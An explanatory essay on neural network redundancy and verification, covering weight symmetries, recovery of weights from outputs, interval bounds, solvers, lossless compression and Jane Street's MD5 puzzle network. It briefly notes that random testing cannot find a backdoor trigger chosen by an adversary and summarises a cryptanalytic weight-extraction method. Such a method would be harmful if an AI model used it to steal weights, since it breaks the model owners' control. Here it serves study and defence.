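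Whole layers can be redundant too. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a following layer with the identity matrix $I$ as its weights and no biases passes them on unchanged:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ih + 0) = h \quad \text{if every entry of } h \text{ is at least } 0$$

We could stack a hundred such layers and the network would look deep without computing anything more. An identity matrix is easy to spot, but two layers can also undo each other without either being an identity matrix. If the first turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(3h_2, 0.5h_1)$ and the second swaps the entries back and multiplies them by 2 and ⅓, the result is $(h_1, h_2)$. Tanh layers can only approximate this, by keeping their pre-activations small. For example, $\tanh(0.01x)/0.01$ is 0.99997 at $x = 1$.

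Sometimes the extra layer does some work, but a single layer could have done it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses the identity $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \min(1, 1-t)$ to show that a network with two hidden layers can be equivalent to a network with one. The same identity gives two ways to write a clamp between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)\bigr) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

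The left side has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the right side has one hidden layer of two units. Comparing the networks layer by layer would not reveal that they compute the same function.

### Reordering, rescaling and hidden matrices

Even a network with nothing to remove has many equivalent sets of weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses matrices to describe the two changes introduced earlier, reordering and rescaling ReLU units. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors, we can replace the weights of two consecutive layers as follows:

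$$W_1 \to PDW_1, \qquad b_1 \to PDb_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2D^{-1}P^{-1}$$

This works because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(PDz) = PD\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A layer of 256 units has about 10<sup>507</sup> possible orders, and each unit can have any positive scale. One can't do this to the output layer, because no later layer would undo the change.

ReLU does not allow us to mix units together, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2)$ is generally different from $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. But if there is no activation function between two linear maps, we can insert any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse:

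$$(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1) = W_2W_1$$

Only the product $W_2W_1$ affects the function. The two matrices could be full of large, irregular numbers even if their product is the identity.

This happens inside the attention heads of language models. To calculate how much one position should attend to another, a head multiplies the first position's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the second position's vector $x'$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two, up to a constant factor:

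$$(W_Qx)^\top(W_Kx') = x^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)x'$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ changes every query and key but leaves every score the same. For instance, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) have a score of 5. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

they become (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5 again. If queries and keys have 128 entries, $M$ has 16,384 entries that we can choose almost freely. Many recent models rotate or normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which leaves less freedom. Anyone who wants to disguise a model's weights, for example to protect privacy, can apply these transformations on purpose.

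Some weights can vary freely only because of the data. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that one can change the first layer's weights in any direction that the input data never uses. If a certain pixel is black (0) in every image, its weight could be 0 or 1,000 without affecting any output. As with saturation, this holds only on the domain, and the weight would matter for an image with that pixel lit.

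### When do the outputs determine a ReLU network's weights?

Rolnick and Körding prove that, apart from a set of exceptions with probability zero, one can recover a ReLU network from its outputs under two assumptions. Neighbouring regions with different patterns of active units must have different linear functions, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross somewhere.

The algorithm queries the network along random lines and repeatedly narrows its search to find the points where the output's slope changes. Each point lies on some unit's boundary. The algorithm fits a flat plane to the boundary near the point, then checks whether the boundary still follows that plane far away. If it does, the unit belongs to the first layer, and the plane gives its weights up to scale and sign. The sign determines which side of the plane the unit is active on, and it can only be recovered from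 the next layer.

Rolnick and Körding tested this on untrained networks, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and on networks trained to memorise 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. The recovered weights were very accurate. However, they varied the width of one layer and gave the others only ten units, and the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights.

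Size is now less of an obstacle to extracting a network's weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) tested an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. An earlier method would have had to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> combinations of signs for each layer. They found all the signs in about half an hour on a 256-core computer, mainly by changing the input slightly so that one unit's pre-activation changed a lot and checking whether the change reached the output. They demonstrated only the recovery of signs, which had been too slow with the earlier method.

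Some of the missing weights are impossible to recover by any method, because the function does not determine them. Rolnick and Körding give the case of two units in consecutive layers that are never active together. Here is a small example:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1\bigr)$$

When $x$ is negative, $w$ has no effect because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0. When $x$ is positive, the outer unit is off for any $w$ that is zero or negative. Changing $w$ from −0.1 to −50 therefore doesn't change $y$ for any input. This redundancy survives small changes to the other weights, unlike redundancy that depends on two tanh units matching exactly.

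Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call this kind of freedom a hidden symmetry and describe three other ways it can arise. A unit may never switch on. A later unit may be off wherever some earlier weights would make a difference, so those weights don't affect the output. Or a layer's outputs may always satisfy a linear equation. For example, if two units always have equal outputs, a unit in the next layer can weight them by 3 and 1 or by 1 and 3 with the same result.

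To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) later proved that its maximum is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, as long as the input and every hidden layer are at least two units wide. We subtract one dimension per hidden unit because we can rescale each unit's weights without changing the function. A ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights, counting biases, so its maximum is 10.

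Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 sets of random weights for each architecture. These are the shares that reached the maximum:

| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The input had the same width as the hidden layers. Most of the deeper networks seem to have had hidden symmetries before training. The shares may be slightly too low, because the method tests only finitely many inputs and so can underestimate the dimension. The networks were narrow, and the results don't show how training affects these symmetries.

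Removing every unnecessary unit makes the remaining weights unique in Sussmann's tanh networks, but Grillo and Montúfar proved that this is not always true of deep ReLU networks. Some deep ReLU networks have no unnecessary units but still belong to a continuous family of networks that compute the same function with different weights. Again, these cases are not isolated, because nearby networks have the same property.

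### Which numbers can have a meaning?

If we can change a number without changing the function, we can't learn what the network does from that number alone. In the cancelling tanh network, we could replace the 3 and the 1 with any other pair of numbers, the same pair in all three units, and the output would still be zero. So it would be wrong to say that the network detects whether $x$ is above −⅓, even though each unit's output changes sign there.

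The weight vector of a whole unit can be misleading too. Suppose two second-layer ReLU units have incoming weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors are perpendicular, which might suggest that the units respond to unrelated things. If the first of the two units feeding them has its output multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights divided by ten, the function stays the same, but the vectors become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.98). So a researcher who compares units by the angle between their weight vectors could conclude that these two are unrelated or that they are nearly opposite, even though the function is the same.

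Quantities that stay the same under these changes are better candidates. For queries and keys, it makes more sense to study $W_Q^\top W_K$ than either matrix separately. For a first-layer ReLU unit, the boundary where it switches on or off does not depend on its scale. And in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, we can calculate how sharply the function bends at a boundary $H$ by adding up the units that share it:

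$$\text{bend at } H = \sum_{i \text{ with boundary } H} a_i\,\|w_i\|$$

Here $a_i$ is a unit's outgoing weight and $\|w_i\|$ is the length of its incoming weight vector, excluding the bias. Grillo and Montúfar prove this formula, which also accounts for duplicate and mirrored units. In the four-unit network that always outputs 1, the bends are 1 − 1 = 0 at $x = 0$ and −1 + 1 = 0 at $x = 1$, so the function must be a straight line.

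In deeper networks, we can multiply the weights along a path from an input to an output. Rescaling a unit on the path doesn't change the product, since it multiplies one weight and divides the next by the same number. But the product may still be meaningless. In the example with $w$, the path through $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a product of $w$, which could be −0.1 or −50 without changing any output. To rule out such cases, we would need to know every way of changing a network's weights without changing its function, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* reports that no general description exists for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

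## How can one show that a network is simpler than it looks?

Since nobody has a complete list of the redundancies in deep ReLU networks, we usually have to show that a network is simple by examining that particular network. The evidence can range from a few test runs to a mathematical proof. Two small networks, each with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, will help to compare the methods. The first has two ReLU units and a connection that carries $x$ straight to the output:

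$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$$

It outputs 0 for every $x$, so we can call it the zero network. The spike network has three ReLU units:

$$y = 10{,}000\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3001) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3002)\bigr]$$

Suppose one network outputs 0 for every input. A second network also outputs 0 almost everywhere, but its output rises to 1 and falls back between inputs of 0.3 and 0.3002. An ideal method would prove that the first network is constant and find the exception in the second.

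### Sampling inputs

The cheapest method is to run the network on random inputs and record the outputs. Suppose that exceptions to our claim (here, nonzero outputs) have probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent samples contain no exception is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

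Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 samples without an exception, we can be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 0.03%.

That bound still allows the spike. Its exception rate is 0.01%, so 10,000 samples miss it 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require 3 billion samples.

The bound also applies only to the distribution we sampled from. The rarity of backdoor triggers among random inputs doesn't help if somebody is choosing inputs to trigger the backdoor. Jane Street's puzzle network, which responds to a single pair of words, would pass any random test we could feasibly run.

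We can also record the range of each unit's pre-activation across a dataset to see which units appear to be dead or always on. Serra, Kumar and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), using all the training images. On average, 32% of the units never switched between on and off in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 41% never did in networks trained on small photographs. The check took seconds. But between 0.6% and 1.2% of these units did switch when the networks were given separate test images. The true share is probably higher, because the test images are only a sample too.

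### Gradients and ablation

A gradient gives slightly more information than a single output. A ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so if the gradient is exactly zero, the output is constant in some region around that input. But the region may be tiny, and the spike network's gradient is zero on 99.99% of its domain even though its output is not constant.

Projected gradient descent often finds exceptions much faster than random sampling. It starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in whichever direction brings the output closer to violating the claim, without leaving the domain. It doesn't help with the spike unless the search happens to start there, because there is no slope to follow anywhere else.

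Ablation means replacing part of a network's computation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and measuring how much the output changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four numbers. They suspected that a component linking attention to the order of the numbers was irrelevant. Setting it to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, which supports their suspicion.

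But ablation can make useless units look important. If we remove $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the zero network, the output at $x = 1$ changes from 0 to −1, even though the intact network always outputs 0. The result also depends on the fixed value we use. In the earlier network of three saturated tanh units, setting $h_1$ to zero changes the output by 1.7, but setting $h_1$ to its average changes the output by less than 0.0002.

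Ablation can also make important units look useless. Suppose two duplicate units each output 0 or 1, and the network computes $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both fixes it at 0.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation covers every input in the domain at once. It works as follows:

1. Write down the lowest and highest value of each input.
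2. For each unit in the next layer, find the lowest possible pre-activation by combining positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. Do the reverse to find the highest.
3. Apply the activation function to both numbers. For functions that never decrease, such as ReLU and tanh, this gives the range of the unit's output.
4. Treat these ranges as the inputs to the next layer and repeat until the output.

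If $W^+$ contains the positive weights of a layer, $W^-$ contains the negative ones, and the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, step 2 is

$$z_{\text{low}} = W^+l + W^-u + b, \qquad z_{\text{high}} = W^+u + W^-l + b$$

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. We did this calculation by hand for the three tanh units, and it was enough to prove that the output stays within 0.001 of zero.

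For the zero network, it does much worse. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so the bounds on $y$ are

$$0 - 1 - 1 = -2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0 + 1 = 2$$

To reach 2, $x$ would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the last. The method doesn't track that $x$ has the same value in every term, so it can't detect that the terms cancel.

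In deep networks this error can grow from layer to layer. Take two units whose outputs $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next recovers $a$ as half the sum of these two values and $b$ as half their difference. The bounds on $a+b$ and $a-b$ are both −2 to 2, and they give the same bounds for the recovered values, twice as wide as necessary. After ten repetitions the bounds would be 1,024 times as wide as necessary.

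Wide bounds are therefore not evidence that a function is complicated. Interval bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim, but they can't prove a false one unless there are bugs or rounding errors. For the spike network, the bounds are about ±14,000, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

We can get tighter bounds by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. On this domain, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between the lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ lies between $-x/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Therefore

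$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{x}{2} - x = \frac12$$

and a similar calculation gives $y \ge -\frac12$. These bounds are four times tighter because most of the $x$ terms now cancel. The choice of lines matters. If we use 0 as the lower line for both units, the bounds are −1 and 1.

### Splitting into cases

No choice of lines brings the bounds to zero, because each ReLU has a bend in the middle of the domain. We can remove the bend by considering positive and negative inputs separately:

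- If $x \ge 0$, the first unit is on and the second is off, so $y = x - 0 - x = 0$.
- If $x \le 0$, the first unit is off and the second is on, so $y = 0 - (-x) - x = 0$.

These cases cover the whole domain, so the network always outputs 0.

It was important to simplify each formula before putting in numbers. Otherwise, plain interval bounds for $x$ between 0 and 1 would give −1 to 1. Cutting the domain into pieces of width $w$ would narrow the bounds to $-w$ and $w$, but it would take 2,000 pieces to get within 0.001 of zero, and no number of pieces would reach exactly zero. With ten inputs cut just as finely, there would be about 10<sup>33</sup> pieces.

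Splitting on whether a unit is on or off avoids this, but every unit that can switch may double the number of cases. A hundred such units have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Many of these may be impossible (in the zero network, the two units are never on together). Branch and bound tries to avoid examining the rest one by one. It first computes bounds for the whole domain. If they don't settle the claim, it splits on one unit and computes new bounds for each half. It splits further only where the claim is still unsettled.

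### Rewriting the network exactly

One can also prove that a network is simpler than it looks by turning it into a simpler one through steps that can't change its output. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) gives an algorithm for doing this to ReLU networks, called LEO. It works through the layers one at a time and applies three main rules.

The first rule removes units with a constant output and moves any contribution they make into the next layer's biases, as we did for saturated units.

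The second rule merges always-on units. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1 and a layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 3)$$

None of these units ever switches off, so $h_3 = h_1 + h_2 - 1$. If the next layer uses $4h_3$, we can delete $h_3$, add 4 to the weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$, and subtract 4 from the bias. We can merge exact duplicates even if they switch off on some inputs.

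The third rule removes a whole layer when all its units are always on. The layer is then linear and merges into the next one:

$$W_2(W_1h + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)h + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

If every unit in a layer is constant, LEO replaces the entire network with a constant. Serra and colleagues did not expect to remove whole layers or networks in practice, except on very small input domains.

Rewriting produces both a simpler network and a proof that it is equivalent to the original, but it finds only patterns that its rules describe. LEO would remove nothing from the zero network because both of the network's units switch.

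### How a solver handles a ReLU

To apply these rules, we need to know which units never switch. Interval bounds show this for some units, and we can use an exact solver for the rest. One popular approach is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula when the variables obey linear constraints and some of them must be whole numbers.

A ReLU isn't linear, but we can encode it with a variable $s$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let $z$ be the pre-activation, $h$ the output and $h'$ the amount by which $z$ falls below zero:

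$$z = h - h', \qquad 0 \le h \le Ms, \qquad 0 \le h' \le M'(1-s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here the constants $M$ and $M'$ are upper limits on $h$ and $h'$, and interval bounds can supply them. If $s = 1$, then $h'$ must be 0, so $h = z$. If $s = 0$, then $h$ must be 0 and $z$ can't be positive. One copy of these constraints for each unit describes the whole network exactly.

We can then find the highest possible pre-activation of any given unit. If it is zero or less, the unit is dead. To prove that a network is constant, we find its largest and smallest outputs and check that they are equal.

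Solvers usually begin by letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve but less accurate. In the zero network, this allows the first unit to be half on. With $x = 0$, $s = \frac12$ and $h = h' = \frac12$, the output would be $\frac12$, which the real network never produces. The solver rules this out by trying $s = 1$ and $s = 0$ separately. The first choice forces $x \ge 0$ and the second forces $x \le 0$, so this is the same split we made by hand. For the spike network, the solver would find the maximum of 1 at $x = 0.3001$, which random sampling could easily miss.

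One part of an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver chooses which units are on, and another checks whether any input is consistent with that choice. When a combination is impossible, the solver records why, so it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason. If all the weights and activations are 1 or −1, we can translate the whole network into true-or-false statements and use a SAT solver, which handles pure logic.

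All these solvers give a definite answer if they finish, but they may not, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units that switch.

### How much of a trained network can we remove?

Serra and colleagues tested LEO on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers. They trained some with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them towards zero. The heavy penalty was five times the light one. The table shows the average share of hidden units that LEO removed, with 31 networks for each combination:

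| Units per layer | No penalty | Light penalty | Heavy penalty | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 8% | 22% | 28–29 seconds |
| 50 | 0% | 15% | 29% | 103–112 seconds |
| 100 | 0% | 15% | 31% | 385–456 seconds |

The light penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 98.00% to 98.14% in the largest networks, while the heavy penalty reduced it to 97.14%. So the most accurate of these networks contained units that did nothing for any possible image. Without the penalty, LEO could not remove any units, as the zeros in the first column show.

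Every unit that LEO removed was dead. In the largest networks with the heavy penalty, nearly half the units were always on, but their weights did not overlap in a way that allowed merging. Over three quarters of the units in those networks never switched, so the networks were simpler than one would infer from the 31%.

The 2020 method solved a separate optimisation problem for each unit. Showing that a unit switches is much easier than showing that it doesn't, because it takes only two inputs, one that turns the unit on and one that turns it off. The 2021 paper's algorithm therefore searches for inputs that put as many units as possible into a state they haven't yet been seen in. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, all the remaining units must be stable. For networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this algorithm was typically 183 times faster than the 2020 method.

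This allowed Serra and colleagues to test networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. They increased the size until most runs for some architecture took more than three hours. On MNIST, they could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from networks trained with a penalty, if these were large enough and as accurate as networks trained without one. Those trained without a penalty were again almost impossible to compress.

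They also compared their results with the common practice of deleting the smallest weights. If both methods deleted the same number of connections, deleting by size would keep 18% of the connections that the exact method proved useless.

### What exact verifiers can handle

Verifiers are programs that prove claims about networks or find counterexamples, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the seven tools that completed that year's contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds, adjusting the slopes of the lines to make the bounds tighter.

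α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems involving 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and computed straight-line bounds but never split problems into cases, proved only 544 claims. The difference suggests that splitting matters a great deal, although α,β-CROWN had other advantages.

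The 94% does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because the people who propose the problems often choose them to be challenging but not hopeless. The tools also have only seconds or minutes for most problems. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

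More importantly, many of the claims cover only a tiny part of the input domain. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but the claims about it concerned small changes to particular photographs. For two small vision transformers, the claim to be checked was that the predicted class is constant in the immediate neighbourhood of one image, where each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

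The claims that covered a whole domain mostly involved networks with very few inputs. For example, one set of problems involved checking whether a control system's safety conditions hold in every state, using networks with two to six inputs and a few thousand weights. Proving that a large image classifier is constant on all images would be much harder, unless loose bounds were enough.

One set of problems came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does so by turning stable units into units that switch. For instance, if a unit's pre-activation $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, then

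$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2$$

The left side never switches, but both units on the right switch at $z = 2$. This is my simplest example, and a verifier could easily recognise it.

Software bugs can also make a verifier's answers wrong. In 2026, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and they eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to a boundary could be wrong in practice.

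### Does an explanation shorten the proof?

A solver may prove a claim by working through millions of cases without showing why it is true. For the zero network, by contrast, the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$ both explains the output and proves the claim in one line. Gross and colleagues used this connection to test whether researchers understand how a network works. If they do, their explanation should help them write a shorter proof of how well it performs.

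Their transformers received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The explanation was that the network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whichever number it attends to. They tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
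|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which requires no understanding of how the network works. The second uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network is right about (5, 9, 2, 7), for example, it is enough to check sequences that still end in 7, have 9 as their largest number, and contain at most one of 5 and 2. So the proof only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers.

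The third proof also uses the finding that the network gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. It assumes that the network handles all of these smaller numbers as badly as it handles the worst one, instead of checking each. In general, it assumes the worst about anything it doesn't check. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which an opponent chooses the replacement values to do as much damage as possible. Unlike an ordinary ablation, the proof gives a guarantee for the whole set of inputs.

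This makes the test demanding, because an explanation that omits something important should lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof. Some of the other proofs replaced the attention scores with a simple approximation based on the explanation, and as expected, they gave better guarantees for networks in which the approximation was more accurate. For the clearest group of these proofs, though, the approximation's accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

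However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. The 70.2% guarantee depends partly on a mathematical trick for bounding sums, and the same kind of proof gives only 34.9% without it. Some cruder ways of bounding the unexplained parts reduced the guarantee to nearly zero. The network's true accuracy was above 99.9% in all these cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, because the method measures both accuracy and simplicity. It cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). In the original experiments, Gross and colleagues used transformers with a single attention layer and an artificial task, and they acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

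The main obstacle to using larger networks is having to assume that errors combine in the worst way, which also made interval bounds so wide. The attention scores in these transformers depend on a product of several matrices. Approximating the product directly caused little error, but when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The errors mostly cancelled in practice, but the researchers had no short explanation of why.

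They suspect that often there isn't one, in which case a proof would have to be long or its guarantee weak, even for a network whose overall behaviour is easy to describe. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center's work on estimation has the same aim. Such estimates might scale better, but they would not rule out a rare exception like the spike.

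## Are there networks that cannot be simplified into something readable?

Jane Street's puzzle network, which outputs 0 on almost every input, is a good test case because one solver tried many of the methods described so far on it. According to the firm, the solver, a university student called Alex, eventually found the answer.

Alex started with the last two layers. All the weights he saw were whole numbers, which training would almost never produce, so somebody must have built the network by hand. The second-to-last layer had 48 biases, which held the same sixteen numbers three times, shifted by one each time. The final layer multiplied the three groups by 1, −2 and 1. For a byte $v$ and its target $x$, this is the equality test from earlier:

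$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

Going through the cases shows why it works:

- If $v < x$, all three terms are 0, because $v - x + 1$ is at most 0.
- If $v = x$, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.
- If $v > x$, the result is $(v-x-1) - 2(v-x) + (v-x+1) = 0$.

This works only for whole numbers. If $v - x$ were 0.5, the result would be 0.5. The formula has the same shape as the spike network, with one spike for each byte.

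Alex now needed an input that would make the earlier layers produce the target bytes. He spent hours looking for recognisable parts by hand and found none. He then wrote the network as an integer program and ran a solver, which never finished.

To make the problem smaller, he looked for redundant units. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the units only copied a value from the previous layer. He could skip these, drop the ReLU in any unit whose incoming weights were all positive, and merge units with identical inputs. Repeating these steps, which resemble the rules in LEO, cut the network from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

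Interval bounds then showed that many of the remaining units had a narrow range, such as 0 to 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, with one true-or-false variable for each possible value of each unit. After a day, the solver had reduced the 200,000 variables to 20,000, and it got no further.

Alex had shown only that these methods couldn't reduce what was left, although Jane Street describes it as irreducibly complex. The network does have a short description: it computes the MD5 hash of its input and compares the result with sixteen fixed bytes. Rules that remove idle units can't find this description, because finding it requires recognising an algorithm.

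Alex reasoned that someone had designed the puzzle, presumably to be solvable, yet it resisted search. This made him suspect a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input and is hard to reverse. A plot of the layer widths showed a pattern that repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This was weak evidence, since the number applied to nearly all of them (and the usual description of MD5 has 64 steps). To identify the function, he ran some strings through the network and compared the values in the second-to-last layer with the output of several hash functions, and only MD5 matched.

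The puzzle's text and code hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words without success. A longer list contained the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

### How much did the weights reveal?

| What Alex learned | How he learned it |
|---|---|
| Somebody built the network by hand | Weights |
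| The last layers compare 16 bytes with a target | Weights, with some help from activations |
| Most units are unnecessary | Weights |
| The network computes a hash function | A guess about the designer, with some help from layer widths |
| The hash function is MD5 | Running the network |
| The network gets MD5 wrong for long inputs | Running the network, then tracing the error through its units |
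| The right input is "bitter lesson" | Searching a word list |

The error with long inputs surprised the network's designers. MD5 uses the length of the input, in bits, in its calculation, and the first few layers of the network are meant to store this length in four bytes. A 48-character input has 384 bits, which should be stored as 128, 1, 0 and 0, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256. The network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0 instead. Alex found this by writing out the steps of MD5, matching them to units by their values, and looking for the first mismatch. The search took him two days and didn't help him solve the puzzle.

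This example does show how easily a description can be wrong. The network accepts up to 55 characters, and the error affects inputs longer than 32. Of all the lowercase strings it accepts, fewer than one in 10<sup>32</sup> is short enough to avoid the error. So "this network computes MD5" is false for nearly every possible input, even though it is true for nearly everything a person would think of typing.

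*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives a much quicker solution. It reads the target from the last two layers, then tries phrases from Sutton's essay and succeeds with the first one, all in about 1.2 seconds. It concludes that the other 2,719 layers were never needed. But the last two layers show only that something produces sixteen bytes, not that it is MD5, and it is hard to see why anyone would start with that essay without already knowing the answer.

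The two accounts also disagree about the output for wrong inputs. For "vegetable dog", Jane Street gives 0 and *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives −15, because the second account leaves out the ReLU after the last layer, which would turn −15 into 0. That account also claims that every wrong input gives −15 or less, which can't be right, because each matching byte adds 1. About 6% of random strings should match at least one byte and give −14 or more.

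The puzzle's release date is unclear. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* says the puzzle came out in February 2026. Jane Street's undated post says the firm was planning it "early last year" and published it "last February". If the post appeared in early 2026, "last February" means February 2025, and the other account may have confused the puzzle's release date with the post's.

### Functions with no short description

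MD5 has a name and a short program, but most functions have neither. A function that takes 20 bits and returns 0 or 1 has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible inputs, so we can write it as a table of about a million bits. If we fill in each entry by tossing a coin, the chance that the table has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 1,000, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

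A network that computes such a table exactly can't have a much shorter description either, whatever method we use. We might still remove redundant units, but about a million bits of information would remain, with no pattern to explain them. The networks that Rolnick and Körding trained to memorise random labels are a small example. "It has memorised these labels" is a true and useful summary, but we can't use it to work out the output for any particular input.

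A constant function has the opposite problem. Its description could hardly be shorter, but it may be very hard to find out that the description is true. To see this, imagine a version of the puzzle network that accepts exactly 16 bytes of any kind and has a random target. There are then as many possible inputs as possible targets. If MD5 behaves like a random function, the chance that no input produces the target is

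$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%, \qquad N = 2^{128}$$

So there is a 37% chance that the network is exactly constant, and nobody has a practical way to find out whether it is.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

We can make this kind of difficulty precise with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false for some variables makes a formula true. Here is a formula with three clauses, all of which have to hold:

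$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{not } x_2)$$

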